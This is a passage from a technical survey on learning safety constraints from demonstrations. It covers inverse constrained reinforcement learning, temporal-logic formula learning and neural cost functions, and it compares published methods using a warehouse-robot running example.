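Reward learning can still help find constraints even though a shared penalty is impossible. Standard inverse constrained reinforcement learning nests searches for a cost function, for the Lagrange multiplier that weights cost against reward, and for the best policy under that weighting. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth showed in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the search for the multiplier is redundant for many hypothesis classes.

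The theorem assumes a known reward and a class of cost functions closed under scaling, meaning that the class contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. The learner can then pick a cost function that already includes the right penalty weight. If rewards and costs are also linear in the same features, the learner can use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer the total reward that explains the behaviour, then subtract the known reward.

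The theorem covers one task at a time, so it does not conflict with the two-dock example. For a new task, Hugessen and colleagues propose reusing the learned cost function as a constraint and searching for a new penalty weight, instead of keeping the old penalty. The learned cost function has an arbitrary scale, so the designer must rescale any nonzero limit to match.

They tested the simpler method on five simulated robots, mostly with bans on part of the robot's path. They ran each method with five random seeds and compared it with an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' three-search method. A basic version broke the rule less often on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned more reward before its first violation on all four. Most of the improvement came from an extra term that pushes the learned cost towards zero on states the demonstrators visited.

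The experiments support the theorem more than they show which method is better. The two methods used different algorithms to optimise the policy, and results varied widely between seeds. When the researchers rebuilt the older method with their own optimiser, it performed poorly. In tests where 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule, the simpler method's advantage in reward was statistically clear only at 20%. The learned costs were also small neural networks, which can satisfy the scaling condition if their output is unbounded, but not if it is limited to between 0 and 1, as in a classifier.

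### All the costs that fit

Since many cost functions explain the same behaviour, a learner can return all of them. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a cost function feasible if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it, and keep those that forbid no more than necessary. Their result for a known reward is that every such cost has the form

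c = A·ζ + (E − γP)·V

A is an action's reward advantage, or how much more reward it would bring than the demonstrator's own choice. ζ is a set of weights that the data do not determine. V is the demonstrator's expected remaining cost in each state. The second term is the remaining cost now minus the discounted remaining cost after the next step, which has the same form as potential shaping. For a hard rule, V is zero, so the second term is zero too. For a soft rule, the result requires a demonstrator who never randomises.

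Suppose that, at a junction with a hard rule, an unused shortcut would bring 2 units more reward than the operator's choice, and an unused aisle would bring 1 unit less. Every cost function in the set assigns a positive cost to the shortcut and zero cost to the aisle. The size of the shortcut's cost is undetermined, but under a hard rule any positive cost is a ban. As before, a wrong reward can produce a false ban. If the operator dislikes the shortcut by 3 units and the learner doesn't know this, the shortcut's true advantage is −1, so the operator would avoid it even without a ban.

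Errors in estimating the dynamics or the demonstrator's policy carry over into the inferred costs, and the bound on the resulting cost errors loosens as the smallest positive advantage shrinks. A shortcut that is barely better than the operator's route is therefore poor evidence about the costs. Yue and colleagues use the bound to choose where a robot should explore next. Their best strategy explores only with policies that could still be optimal, and it clearly outperformed the alternatives they tested.

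### Learning the goals and the rule together

Some methods try to estimate each demonstrator's goals while they learn the rule. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) assumes that demonstrators fall into a fixed number of types. Each type has its own linear reward, and all obey the same hard ban on certain cells. The recordings are not labeled by demonstrator. The method repeatedly estimates the probability that each recording came from each type, adjusts each type's reward weights, and adds forbidden cells one at a time by likelihood, as Scobee and Sastry do.

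In the test grid, one type of demonstrator preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and water was forbidden. From ten runs of each type, the program recovered the main preferences and the water cells, but it also forbade some ordinary cells that no demonstrator had visited. On a 5 by 5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the likelihood method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural method of Anwar and colleagues. Those two methods assume a known reward and a single type of demonstrator.

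The separation into types seems to have contributed little to this result. Over 50 repetitions, the average error was 0.0267 with one type and 0.0233 with two. The F1 score, which combines the share of true bans found with the share of reported bans that are real, was 0.891 with one type and 0.907 with two, a gap much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Two types did fit the recordings slightly better. The program also learned that both types dislike water, as they did in the simulation. Dislike and a ban were thus both reasons to avoid water, and the method cannot show that the ban was needed as well. Its designer must also choose the number of types in advance.

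### Who chooses the features?

All these results depend on features that somebody supplied. If a feature is missing, CoCoRL's safety guarantee can fail without warning, as it does for the warehouse's speed rule when the only features are average speed and average distance to the nearest person. An obedient operator drives at 1.5 metres per second when 5 metres from people and at 0.5 when 1 metre away, for equal numbers of steps. The averages are 1 metre per second and 3 metres. A robot that drives at 1.5 when 1 metre from people and at 0.5 when 5 metres away, also for equal numbers of steps, has the same averages, so the learner certifies it as safe after a single obedient demonstration.

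If a feature counts the steps spent above 0.5 metres per second within 3 metres of a person, every obedient operator scores zero on it. The hull then permits only a score of zero, which is exactly the rule. But a designer who can write that feature already knows the rule, as with the memory bit for the food store.

Unnecessary features can increase the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Using one feature for each pair of state and action leaves nothing out, but a 10 by 10 grid with five actions then needs 500 features. In the simplest tests by Lindner and colleagues, the number of demonstrations needed rose with the number of features, but the number of true limits made no noticeable difference.

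The junction experiment had nine features available: three for the direction taken, one each for speed and heading, and four for speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road. The constraint learner received only the last four, which the hidden limits used. Lindner and colleagues note that the method also works with all nine but needs more, and more varied, demonstrations. With all nine, the transfer from turning to driving straight on would require that variety, because every demonstration in that test turned left or right. Each demonstration, and every mixture of them, would have scored zero on the feature for going straight, so the learner would have ruled out driving straight across the junction however many turns it was shown.

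## Which prohibitions need a logical formula?

A logical formula can express the warehouse's speed limit without a ready-made feature, by joining separate conditions on speed and distance. If an unstable load is also forbidden at any speed, the forbidden states are those where

(speed > 0.5 and distance < 3) or load unstable

This formula is in *disjunctive normal form*: "or" joins the alternatives, and "and" joins the conditions within each one. When every condition is a threshold, each alternative is a box, so the formula describes a union of boxes. For rules about single states, formulas therefore add little beyond the ability to mix measurements with yes-or-no facts. They are more useful when a prohibition depends on the order of events.

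### Rules from a decision tree

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, learn rules about single states from permitted behaviour alone. Their program starts with the smallest box that contains every demonstrated state. It estimates how densely the examples lie along each feature, cuts the box where they form separate clusters, and repeats this inside each piece. The leaves of the resulting tree are boxes, and the formula forbids every state outside them.

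In the simplest example, an agent crosses a square from the lower left to the upper right and avoids a forbidden block. Two boxes cover the three demonstrations, one along the bottom and one up the right-hand side. The formula lists six forbidden regions, most of which are places where the agent had no reason to go.

To remove the surplus, Baert and colleagues turn the formula into a cost, 1 for a forbidden state and 0 for any other, and train a new agent to earn reward under it. They count how often the agent breaks each alternative in the formula and drop those it rarely breaks. In the example, only the region above the bottom strip remains, because a reward-seeking agent tries to cut through it. Learning the tree requires no reward, but pruning assumes that an agent seeking reward would have reason to break a real prohibition, so it will also delete a real prohibition if the training task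 gives the agent no such reason.

Baert and colleagues justify the method with the safety argument of Lindner and colleagues, which requires the permitted set to be convex. A union of boxes is not always convex, although Baert and colleagues state that it is. The two boxes in their own example form an L, which is not convex. The safety guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the tree.

They also learned rules from recordings of cars on German motorways, using ten features for speed, the positions of nearby cars and the distances to the edges of the road. Nobody knows the drivers' true rules, so the researchers counted crashes and departures from the road instead of violations. Agents trained with the learned rules crashed and left the road less often than both agents without constraints and agents with hand-designed penalties, and they earned more reward.

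Some of the learned rules are sensible, such as keeping a distance of about 19 metres to the next car in the lane. Others reflect gaps in the recordings. One forbids speeds below 20.67 metres per second (about 74 kilometres per hour), so a car in a traffic jam would break it. Another forbids staying in the right-hand lane when the lane to its left is nearly empty. Baert and colleagues call this rule debatable, and German traffic law requires drivers to keep right.

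They also acknowledge that the learned rules can be no better than the demonstrations and transfer poorly between tasks. A deeper tree fits the demonstrations more tightly and can forbid harmless states that nobody visited. Their formulas cannot refer to time, an extension they leave for future work.

### Two trips with the same steps

The food store rule depends on what the robot touched earlier, which a cost on its current position and action cannot take into account. Suppose a central hall leads to three rooms, one with chemicals, one with a sink and one with food. The robot makes two trips:

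- hall, chemicals, hall, sink, hall, food store;
- hall, sink, hall, chemicals, hall, food store.

The rule permits the trip on which the robot washes after touching chemicals and forbids the one on which it washes before. If the state records only the robot's position, both trips contain the same states and actions in a different order, so any cost function that allows every step of the first trip also allows every step of the second.

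*Linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, can tell the trips apart. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- G p: p holds at every step from now on ("always");
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually");
- X p: p holds at the next step;
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that ("until").

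The warehouse rule becomes

G( chemicals → not( (not wash) U food ) )

The part "(not wash) U food" means that the robot reaches the food store without washing on the way. The whole formula forbids this after the robot touches chemicals.

*Signal temporal logic* replaces the yes-or-no facts with inequalities on measurements and allows time windows. It also gives each run a *robustness*, the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the formula. For the rule "during the first 60 seconds, speed is always at most 0.5", robustness is 0.5 minus the top speed in that window. A robot that peaks at 0.42 scores 0.08, and one that peaks at 0.6 scores −0.1. A learner can use these scores to tell a near miss from a large violation.

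### Turning the formula back into a state rule

A program can translate a temporal formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that follows a run step by step and stores only the information needed to check the rule. Three memory states are enough for the food store. The table shows how each event moves the automaton between them.

| Memory | Robot touches chemicals | Robot washes | Robot enters food store |
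|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean |
| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

If the designer adds the automaton's memory to the robot's state, the prohibition again applies to a single step: do not enter the food store while the memory reads "contaminated". This is the memory bit from the start of the report, but the designer no longer has to guess it, because the learner proposes a formula and the translation supplies the memory.

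### The formula that forbids nothing

If a learner sees only permitted runs, a rule that forbids nothing fits them as well as a rule that permits only those runs, and formulas can express both. The formula "true" forbids nothing, and no formula is shorter, so a learner that prefers short formulas will choose it. The same preference helps when the examples also include forbidden runs.

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) avoids both extremes by limiting the formula's size and then searching for one that permits as little as possible. Size is the number of distinct parts in a formula, and the food store formula has eight. The program starts with the formula "true" and uses a logic solver to find another formula within the limit that fits the examples. If the new formula is stricter, it replaces the old one. Otherwise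 the program creates a forbidden run that rules out the new formula. This repeats until the solver finds no other formula.

The result need not be unique. If two formulas fit, joining them with "and" gives a stricter formula that also fits, but it may exceed the size limit. So the limit removes closure under intersection, the property that gave the cautious learner a single safe answer. Roy and colleagues' method returns one of the possible answers, which may permit something that the true rule forbids.

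The researchers generated 10,000 permitted runs from each of 12 common rule patterns and allowed formulas of up to ten parts. The better of their two programs returned a formula at least as strict as the true rule for five patterns. For the other seven, the learned formula permitted at least one run that the true rule forbids. Two of the patterns, as written, have more than ten parts, so the class may have been too small for them. The researchers also limited the program to runs of up to eight steps when it checked whether one formula was stricter than another. To be sure, it would have to consider runs of up to a number of steps that is 617 digits long.

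A tight formula also captures patterns that come from habit or physics. From recordings of a simulated drone, Roy and colleagues learned that the drone always glides or never glides, and that a change of heading always comes with a change of roll. These patterns describe how the drone flies, and nothing suggests that anyone had forbidden the alternatives.

TeLEx, which Susmit Jha and colleagues described in 2019, fills in the missing numbers in a formula template written by the designer. It chooses numbers so that the recorded runs satisfy the formula by a small margin. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) applies TeLEx to 20 runs along a corridor, ten on each side of an obstacle, using three hand-written templates. One template puts a single box around all the positions. Any box that contains runs on both sides of the obstacle also covers part of the obstacle, so a robot that obeys the formula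 may still crash, however tightly the program fits the box.

### Using the demonstrator's detours

Neither a small permitted set nor a tight fit takes account of what the demonstrator wanted. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, apply the argument from cheaper routes to whole formulas:

1. The program proposes a formula that fits the demonstrations, starting with the shortest.
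2. A planner looks for a run that satisfies this formula but costs clearly less than the demonstrator's.
3. If it finds one, the formula must be missing a rule, so the program adds the cheaper run to its forbidden examples and tries again.

The formula "true" fails as soon as a demonstrator takes a detour that is far enough from optimal. If the class contains the true formula and the planner always finds a better run when one exists, the method returns the shortest formula under which every demonstration is close enough to optimal. The planner used in the experiments was not guaranteed to find a better run whenever one existed.

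Chou and colleagues compared their method with TeLEx on a path that detoured through a required region on the way to a goal. Repeated runs of TeLEx returned different regions, because many regions fit the path equally tightly. Their own method recovered the region exactly, although both methods were given the form of the rule in advance.

A learner that relies on detours gets no evidence of a required order when the shortest route already follows it. In another test, a robot had to fetch a mug, then visit a coffee machine, then go to a goal. On one floor plan, the program learned that the mug came before the coffee but not that the coffee came before the goal, because the shortest route passed the coffee machine before the goal anyway. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back for coffee, and the program learned the full order from the two demonstrations together. Likewise,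 if the warehouse sink stands on the shortest path from the chemicals to the food store, the operators' trips along that path give no evidence of the washing rule.

The method also worked on a robot arm with seven joints that had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup level after grasping it. From two demonstrations recorded by a person in virtual reality, the program went through three candidate rules, taking 30 minutes for each. The first let the robot press the button and grasp the cup in either order, and required a level cup only after the robot reached the customer. The third was the true rule. The program ignored two irrelevant objects, even though both demonstrations passed through one of them.

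One demonstration may not be enough to identify a prohibition. In a test, a simulated drone had to visit three places and avoid a building. After one demonstration, the program returned a formula that required the drone to visit the building and avoid one of the three places. A second demonstration corrected the error.

### Searching without a template

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) extends inverse constrained reinforcement learning to temporal formulas. The method, inverse logic-constraint learning, assumes a known reward and alternates between searching for a formula and searching for a policy.

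The formula search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with simple formulas such as "always p" or "p until q", where each condition compares one state variable with an adjustable threshold. Ten state variables give 860 such formulas, and the program may use only some of them. It then swaps branches between formulas, inserts or deletes operators, and tunes the thresholds. A formula's score is the share of earlier policies' runs that it rejects, or zero if it rejects even one demonstration. A penalty that grows with the formula's size is also applied.

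The policy search looks for the policy with the highest reward under the selected formula. The program adds the formula's automaton to the state to give the policy the memory it needs. A temporal formula can only be evaluated on a whole run, which makes it hard to tell which step was at fault. Cho and colleagues therefore assign each step the average cost of the recorded runs that contain it. A run's cost depends on whether it breaks the formula and how badly. The program then adds runs of the new policy to the set that the next formula should reject.

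Some of these runs may be harmless, so later formulas are not always better. After the last round, the program picks the formula whose policy comes closest to the demonstrators' actions.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. The table's last column gives results for one learned formula per task in new environments. It includes only runs that obeyed the learned formula, so any violation of the true rule points to an error in the formula.

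| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Never touch red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, then green, then blue | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and nowhere else | 100 | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg touching the hole once it tilts far enough, and touching the gripper until it is fully in | 100 | 11.2% |

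For the rule about avoiding red and blue, the learned formula has its brackets in a different place but means almost the same. It keeps the robot at least 0.205 from red, where the true limit is 0.2, and 0.267 from blue, where it is 0.25. The formula for visiting the colours in order has a loophole. It reads

( (F blue) U green ) U red

A run that starts at red satisfies this formula immediately, even if it never visits green or blue. That may explain some of the violations.

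The researchers compared the logical method with three neural constraint learners, including that of Anwar and colleagues, and with two imitation learners that divide a task into stages. The logical method had the lowest violation rate on every training task, but its rate reached 32.5% on the rule about red and blue. In new environments, every other learner broke the rule on more than 85.9% of runs, except one imitation learner that often got stuck at the start of the wiping task.

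This comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because the three neural constraint learners judged single states, and no amount of training could have taught them to visit red, green and blue in order. A fairer comparison would use a network that receives the run so far as input. The wiping task is stronger evidence, because its rule, at least as the researchers describe it in words, depends only on the current position and force, and the neural learners still did badly.

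A policy trained with a good formula can still break the true rule. When Cho and colleagues trained policies for pegs in more steeply tilted holes, 63.3% of runs broke the rule, though mostly by small amounts. They attribute this partly to counting a run as a failure if it has a single bad step, and partly to a training method that trades violations against reward. After four hours of training for each experiment, a real robot arm also inserted pegs at three new angles and kept the peg in contact with the hole, but the researchers do not report its violation rate.

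### Labels instead of detours

If someone labels runs as safe or unsafe, the formula "true" no longer fits. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start with ten safe runs, ten unsafe runs and a formula template whose numbers are unknown. Their program chooses the numbers that misclassify the fewest runs, trains a policy under the resulting formula, and collects labels for 50 runs of that policy. It repeats this until enough of the runs are safe. In the experiments, a program with access to the true rule labeled the runs in place of a person.

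On a task with two walls, the program needed nine rounds on average, or about 470 labelled runs in all. It placed the walls at −0.93 and 1.064 when they were at −1.20 and 1.00, so it was too strict on one side and too lax on the other. For a running robot, it learned a speed limit of 3.35 instead of 3.21. This formula still classified every labelled run correctly, because none had a top speed between the two limits.

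On the hardest task, which had eight hazards at unknown positions, the method's average cost per episode was 24.3, compared with 4.9 for a robot that knew the rule and 48.8 for one trained without constraints. All three templates had the form "never enter a state where…", so these tests show that the method can learn thresholds but don't test whether it can learn an order of events. The method also has to produce unsafe runs for someone to label, which is acceptable in a simulator but not around a real leaking machine.

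### The price of a richer language

The number of possible formulas grows quickly with their length. With three named facts, four operators that apply to one part and four that join two, there are about 380,000 formulas of seven parts and 3.5 million of eight. Each further part multiplies the number by about nine. With ten named facts, there are about 170 million formulas of eight parts. Many of these formulas mean the same thing, but the program still has to avoid or recognise the duplicates.

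The named facts must also exist before the search begins. No formula can mention washing if the log doesn't record when the robot washed. Chou and colleagues can learn the region where a fact holds, but the designer must specify how many facts there are and what shape the regions have. Cho and colleagues learn thresholds on state variables, but for the peg task they added the peg's distances from the hole and the gripper, the quantities the true rule uses.

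Errors in the log can be as damaging as missing facts. If a faulty sensor misses one wash, a trip to the food store that obeyed the rule appears to break it, and a learner that must accept every demonstration discards the correct formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for up to k wrong entries in each recording. Its program considers every version of a run within k changes and requires at least one of them to fit. On runs with errors, it recovered formulas closer to the true ones than earlier methods did. But the number of versions rises steeply with k. A run of 50 steps with three facts has 151 versions with at most one error and 11,326 with at most two. The method also needs examples of forbidden runs.

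Even with a perfect log, several formulas may fit, and the shortest may be dangerous. Suppose every recorded trip to the food store includes exactly one wash, after any contact with chemicals. The warehouse rule explains these trips, and so does

not( (not wash) U food )

which requires only that the robot wash at some point before it first enters the food store. This formula has five parts instead of eight, so a learner that prefers short formulas will choose it. The robot may then wash, handle solvent and drive straight in among the food.

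One well-chosen question can expose the mistake, even though more trips of the same kind will not. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) studies such questions. In this example, the learner could ask the manager whether the robot may enter the food store after washing and then touching chemicals. The answer "no" rules out the shorter formula without the robot having to make the trip.

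## What does a neural cost function recover?

A neural network needs only raw measurements, such as positions, speeds and joint angles, whereas a formula can refer to washing only if someone has defined "wash". If the measurements are sufficient, the hypothesis class is rarely too small to contain the true rule. But many settings of the network's weights fit the same demonstrations, and the training procedure determines which one is learned.

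### Training by likelihood

Anwar and colleagues start from Scobee and Sastry's model, in which a demonstrator chooses a route with a probability that grows with its reward. Their network gives each state and action a permission score ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A run's score is the product of its steps' scores, and the model becomes

P(run) = exp(β · reward of the run) · ζ(run) / Z

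where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible runs. There are far too many runs to add up, but training needs only the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights so that the demonstrations become more probable. That direction is

average of ∇ log ζ(run) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(run) over the learner's own runs

The learner's own runs come from a policy trained to earn as much reward as it can under the current rule.

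Suppose every operator leaves the dock and takes the long aisle. The robot also leaves the dock on every run but takes the short aisle on 80% of runs and the long one on 20%. If the network could adjust each log score separately, the update would be 1 − 1 = 0 for leaving the dock, 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 for the long aisle and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for the short one. The short aisle becomes less permitted, and the robot retrains and perhaps finds another shortcut. The cycle repeats until the robot's runs resemble the operators'.

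An aisle that neither the operators nor the robot enters gets an update of zero. A real network still gives it a score, because all states share the same weights and lowering the score of one aisle changes the scores of others. The score for unvisited floor therefore depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and what it learned elsewhere. Unlike the box learner of Chou and colleagues, the network cannot mark a state as "unsure".

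Likelihood alone favours forbidding everything the demonstrators did not do, so Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser, a penalty of

δ · Σ |1 − ζ(run)|

summed over the demonstrations and the learner's runs. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the learner prefers few prohibitions. This term also acts directly only on states that somebody visited.

The policy step also needs a compromise, because the network's scores never reach exactly 1. Even if every step in a 100-step run scores 0.99, the product is only 0.37. If the learner required a total cost of exactly zero, no policy would qualify. Anwar and colleagues therefore set a very small positive limit, which slightly softens the hard ban they intend. A multiplier raises the penalty for violations for as long as the policy's cost exceeds that limit.

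Training a new policy after each adjustment would be slow, so the program reuses old runs for several updates. It weights each step by its new score divided by its old one, and stops reusing the runs when the rule has changed too much for them to be a fair sample.

In one test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track but could earn more by stepping back and forth on a single reward tile. The learned constraint stopped this. In two other tests, simulated robots with 18 and 113 state variables had to keep their horizontal position at −3 or above, and the method matched the experts' performance in both. A rival method that added the logarithm of the permission score to the reward did too, but its rule later proved far too strict for other robots.

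### Several jobs, one rule

Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe constraint learning as a game in which two players alternate. One picks the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost is no higher than the expert's under the current candidate cost function. The other picks a new cost function, the one that assigns the highest cost to all the policies chosen so far, relative to the expert's.

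They prove that at least one candidate from this game leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true rule at most slightly more than the expert does. This margin shrinks as the rounds continue. The expert need not be optimal. The theorem is about the policy's behaviour, so the candidate itself may differ from the true rule.

The theorem requires the hypothesis class to contain the true rule and to be convex. The proof uses the first condition because it relies on the second player having been able to choose the true rule and penalize the policy for breaking it. Convexity means that any mixture of two cost functions in the class is also in the class. Linear costs on fixed features meet this condition, but networks of a fixed size generally don't, because representing the average of two networks usually takes a larger one. The proof therefore doesn't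 cover the networks that Kim and colleagues use in their hardest experiment.

With only one job, the second player can do well by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. Adding jobs restricts it in two ways. Operators doing different jobs cross different parts of the floor, and the learner discards any rule that one of them breaks. Each job also makes different shortcuts useful to the robot, which gives the learner evidence about places the robot had no reason to enter on the other jobs.

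According to Kim and colleagues, identifying the rule completely from data on several jobs would take as many independent, optimal experts as there are pairs of state and action, all of them held back by the rule. A 10 by 10 floor with five actions would need 500. They call this too strong a goal and aim instead for good results on average over new jobs drawn from the same source as the old ones. The number of jobs needed for this grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. By their formula, the 33.5 million possible forbidden sets on the 5 by 5 floor need only two to three times as many jobs as the 225 rectangles, although the class is 149,000 times as large. However, an average guarantee allows the learned rule to be badly wrong in places where new jobs seldom lead.

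Kim and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in a maze where it could pass through walls but incurred a cost for doing so. They published maps of 100 squares, 36 of which were wall.

| Data | Wall squares found | Free squares wrongly forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| One job | 36 | 15 |
| Ten jobs, ten networks, scores averaged | 36 | 16 |
| Ten jobs, ten networks, highest score kept | 36 | 33 |
| Ten jobs, one shared network | 36 | 0 |

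The false walls in the single-job map would have blocked more than half of the ten jobs. Averaging ten separate networks did not help, because each had already marked floor that only the other jobs used as forbidden. The shared network had to fit all the demonstrations at once. The set such a game recovers also depends on how the machine moves, so it may differ from the failure set.

### Few violations can hide a wrong rule

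A learner that forbids everything never breaks the true rule, so *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses two measures to compare learned constraints. It reports how often a policy trained under the learned rule breaks the true one during a run, and how much reward the policy collects before breaking it.

In tests on five simulated robots and two highway tasks, no method did best on every task. With a walking robot, the method that adds a penalty to the reward never broke the rule, but it collected a reward of only 28. The likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues collected 127 and broke the rule on 19% of runs. On the highway task with a minimum gap between cars, the penalty method had the fewest violations and by far the worst reward, partly because its car often left the road.

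Each hidden rule was a single threshold, yet the likelihood method's policy broke the rule on 40% of runs with one robot and 88% with another. The network was more than flexible enough to represent these rules, but training did not recover them.

Neither figure measures whether the learner found the right rule. To check that, Liu and colleagues drew the learned constraints for four grids of 7 by 7 cells. Most algorithms produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but their forbidden regions differed greatly from the true ones and were usually too large. The regularisers meant to keep the regions small had little effect.

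In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added moderate noise to the robots' motion, and two of the methods broke the rule less often. The researchers attribute this to the noise making the learned rules stricter. The violation rate alone would wrongly suggest that the methods had learned better from the noisier data.

### Ways to narrow a network

A designer who does not know the rule's shape can still restrict what a network is likely to return, for example by making the rule stricter where there is little evidence. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The network compares a run with every demonstration and returns two numbers that act like counts of evidence for and against the run being permitted. These numbers define a beta distribution, a spread of plausible values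 between 0 and 1 for the permission score. The learner then uses a low value from that spread instead of the average.

Suppose the comparisons amount to nine pieces of evidence in favour of a run and none against. The average permission is 0.91, but the value that the true score exceeds with 90% probability is 0.79. With 99 pieces of evidence in favour, the two figures are 0.99 and 0.98. So more demonstrations loosen the rule at the same confidence level. If the rule is so strict that the robot can't earn the reward the user wants, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

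The experiments mostly followed this pattern. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% on four of five robots. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method performed poorly. With the walking robot and 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

Subramanian and colleagues expect 70% confidence to give a violation rate below 30%, but confidence and violation rate are different quantities. If the learned rule is too lax at a single doorway, a robot that uses that doorway every day will break the true rule every day, however strict the learned rule is elsewhere. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that no violations will occur. The method is also slow because it compares each new run with every demonstration.

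A second approach looks more carefully for examples of what is forbidden. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, object that the likelihood update treats everything the learner's policy does as possibly forbidden. Where the policy and the demonstrators visit the same states, the two halves of the update push the score in opposite directions, and the network may end up forbidding something a demonstrator did.

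Their program labels the demonstrated states as permitted and leaves the policy's states unlabelled. It keeps only the policy runs that beat the demonstration by a chosen margin, since these probably break a rule somewhere. In these runs, it marks a state as forbidden if its average distance to the k nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the two groups. Some demonstrators may have passed very close to the real boundary, so the program also adds the state from each run that lies nearest to the group already marked as forbidden.

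The distance threshold restricts which prohibitions the learner can recover, much as a hypothesis class does in other methods. At zero, the learner forbids almost every state that a suspicious run passes through and the demonstrators did not visit. At half a metre, it allows small departures from the demonstrated paths. But a robot that takes a shortcut over the slippery patch may cross harmless floor on the way there, and if that floor is far from every recorded path, the learner will forbid it too. Peng and Billard admit that choosing the threshold can be tricky. In their four test environments, the method recovered curved boundaries more accurately than the competing methods.

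Removing inputs narrows the class more directly. Kim and colleagues did this by hand in their simpler tests. With speed as the only input, a linear cost converged on the true limit of 0.75, and with position as the only input, it converged on the true boundary line. When they added noise to the experts' actions, the learner no longer recovered the limits exactly, though its policies earned more reward than the experts and were just as safe.

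Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, proposes choosing the inputs with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples. For each value of a feature, the test calculates the share of each sample at or below that value, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If operators drive at or below 0.5 metres per second for 90% of their time near people, and a robot that ignores the rule does so for 40%, the gap is at least 0.5 and speed looks relevant. If battery levels are nearly the same in both samples, the designer can drop battery level as an input.

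Testing one feature at a time can miss a rule that combines features. In the earlier example, the operator drives fast far from people and slowly near them, and the robot does the reverse. Their speeds have the same distribution, and so do their distances. The gap is zero for both features, so the test would discard the two inputs the speed rule depends on.

The designer can also keep the class wide and choose better data, as the 2025 work on active constraint learning does using the uncertainty estimates of a Gaussian process. A plain network doesn't provide such estimates and may give a confident score to floor that nobody has visited, so a designer who wants to request useful demonstrations needs a separate measure of the network's uncertainty.

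### The same problem with a narrow class and a wide one

In related experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested a known form and a neural network for the rule. Both versions use the earlier argument that, on a locally optimal route, if the demonstrator doesn't make a small change that would raise the reward, a rule must forbid it. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions express this as a balance between the slope of the reward and an opposing term from the rule. Each possible contact with the rule has a multiplier, which measures the strength of that opposition and must be zero away from the rule's edge.

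The form of the rule was known, so the program needed to find only one number. It learned the machine's motion from a single demonstration, then searched for the limit that best balanced the slopes along that demonstration. The table compares the results with those of ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from a fixed set of recordings. Zhang and colleagues gave ICSDICE the same class of rules, with one unknown number.

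| Machine | True value | Balance method | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (squared obstacle radius) | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter (squared obstacle radius) | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah (lowest position) | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt (lowest position) | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

For the last two machines, a higher number means a stricter rule. On BlockedAnt, the balance method forbade almost a full unit of permitted space, while ICSDICE permitted almost a full unit of forbidden space. Both learners could have returned the true limit of −3.0. Zhang and colleagues link their error to demonstrations that satisfied the balance conditions less well. ICSDICE also used additional, possibly unsafe recordings and a different measure of fit. Even when a class contains the true rule and has only one unknown number, a learner can return a limit that is too strict or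 too loose.

When the form of the rule is unknown, a neural network replaces the number. One part of its training penalises imbalance along the demonstrations, positive costs on demonstrated states, and multipliers that are active away from the boundary. It also discourages very negative costs on demonstrated states, which would put the boundary far from them. Applying the balance conditions to whole routes made training numerically unstable, so the program treats each step separately as an approximation.

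The other part uses the better-scoring alternatives described earlier as examples of violations. The program makes them by randomly altering actions in 24-step stretches of the demonstrations and predicting the outcomes, so the robot never has to carry them out.

The researchers tested the network in four simulated mazes with differently shaped obstacles. The last three columns show the share of time a robot spent inside the true forbidden region when it planned its route with each map.

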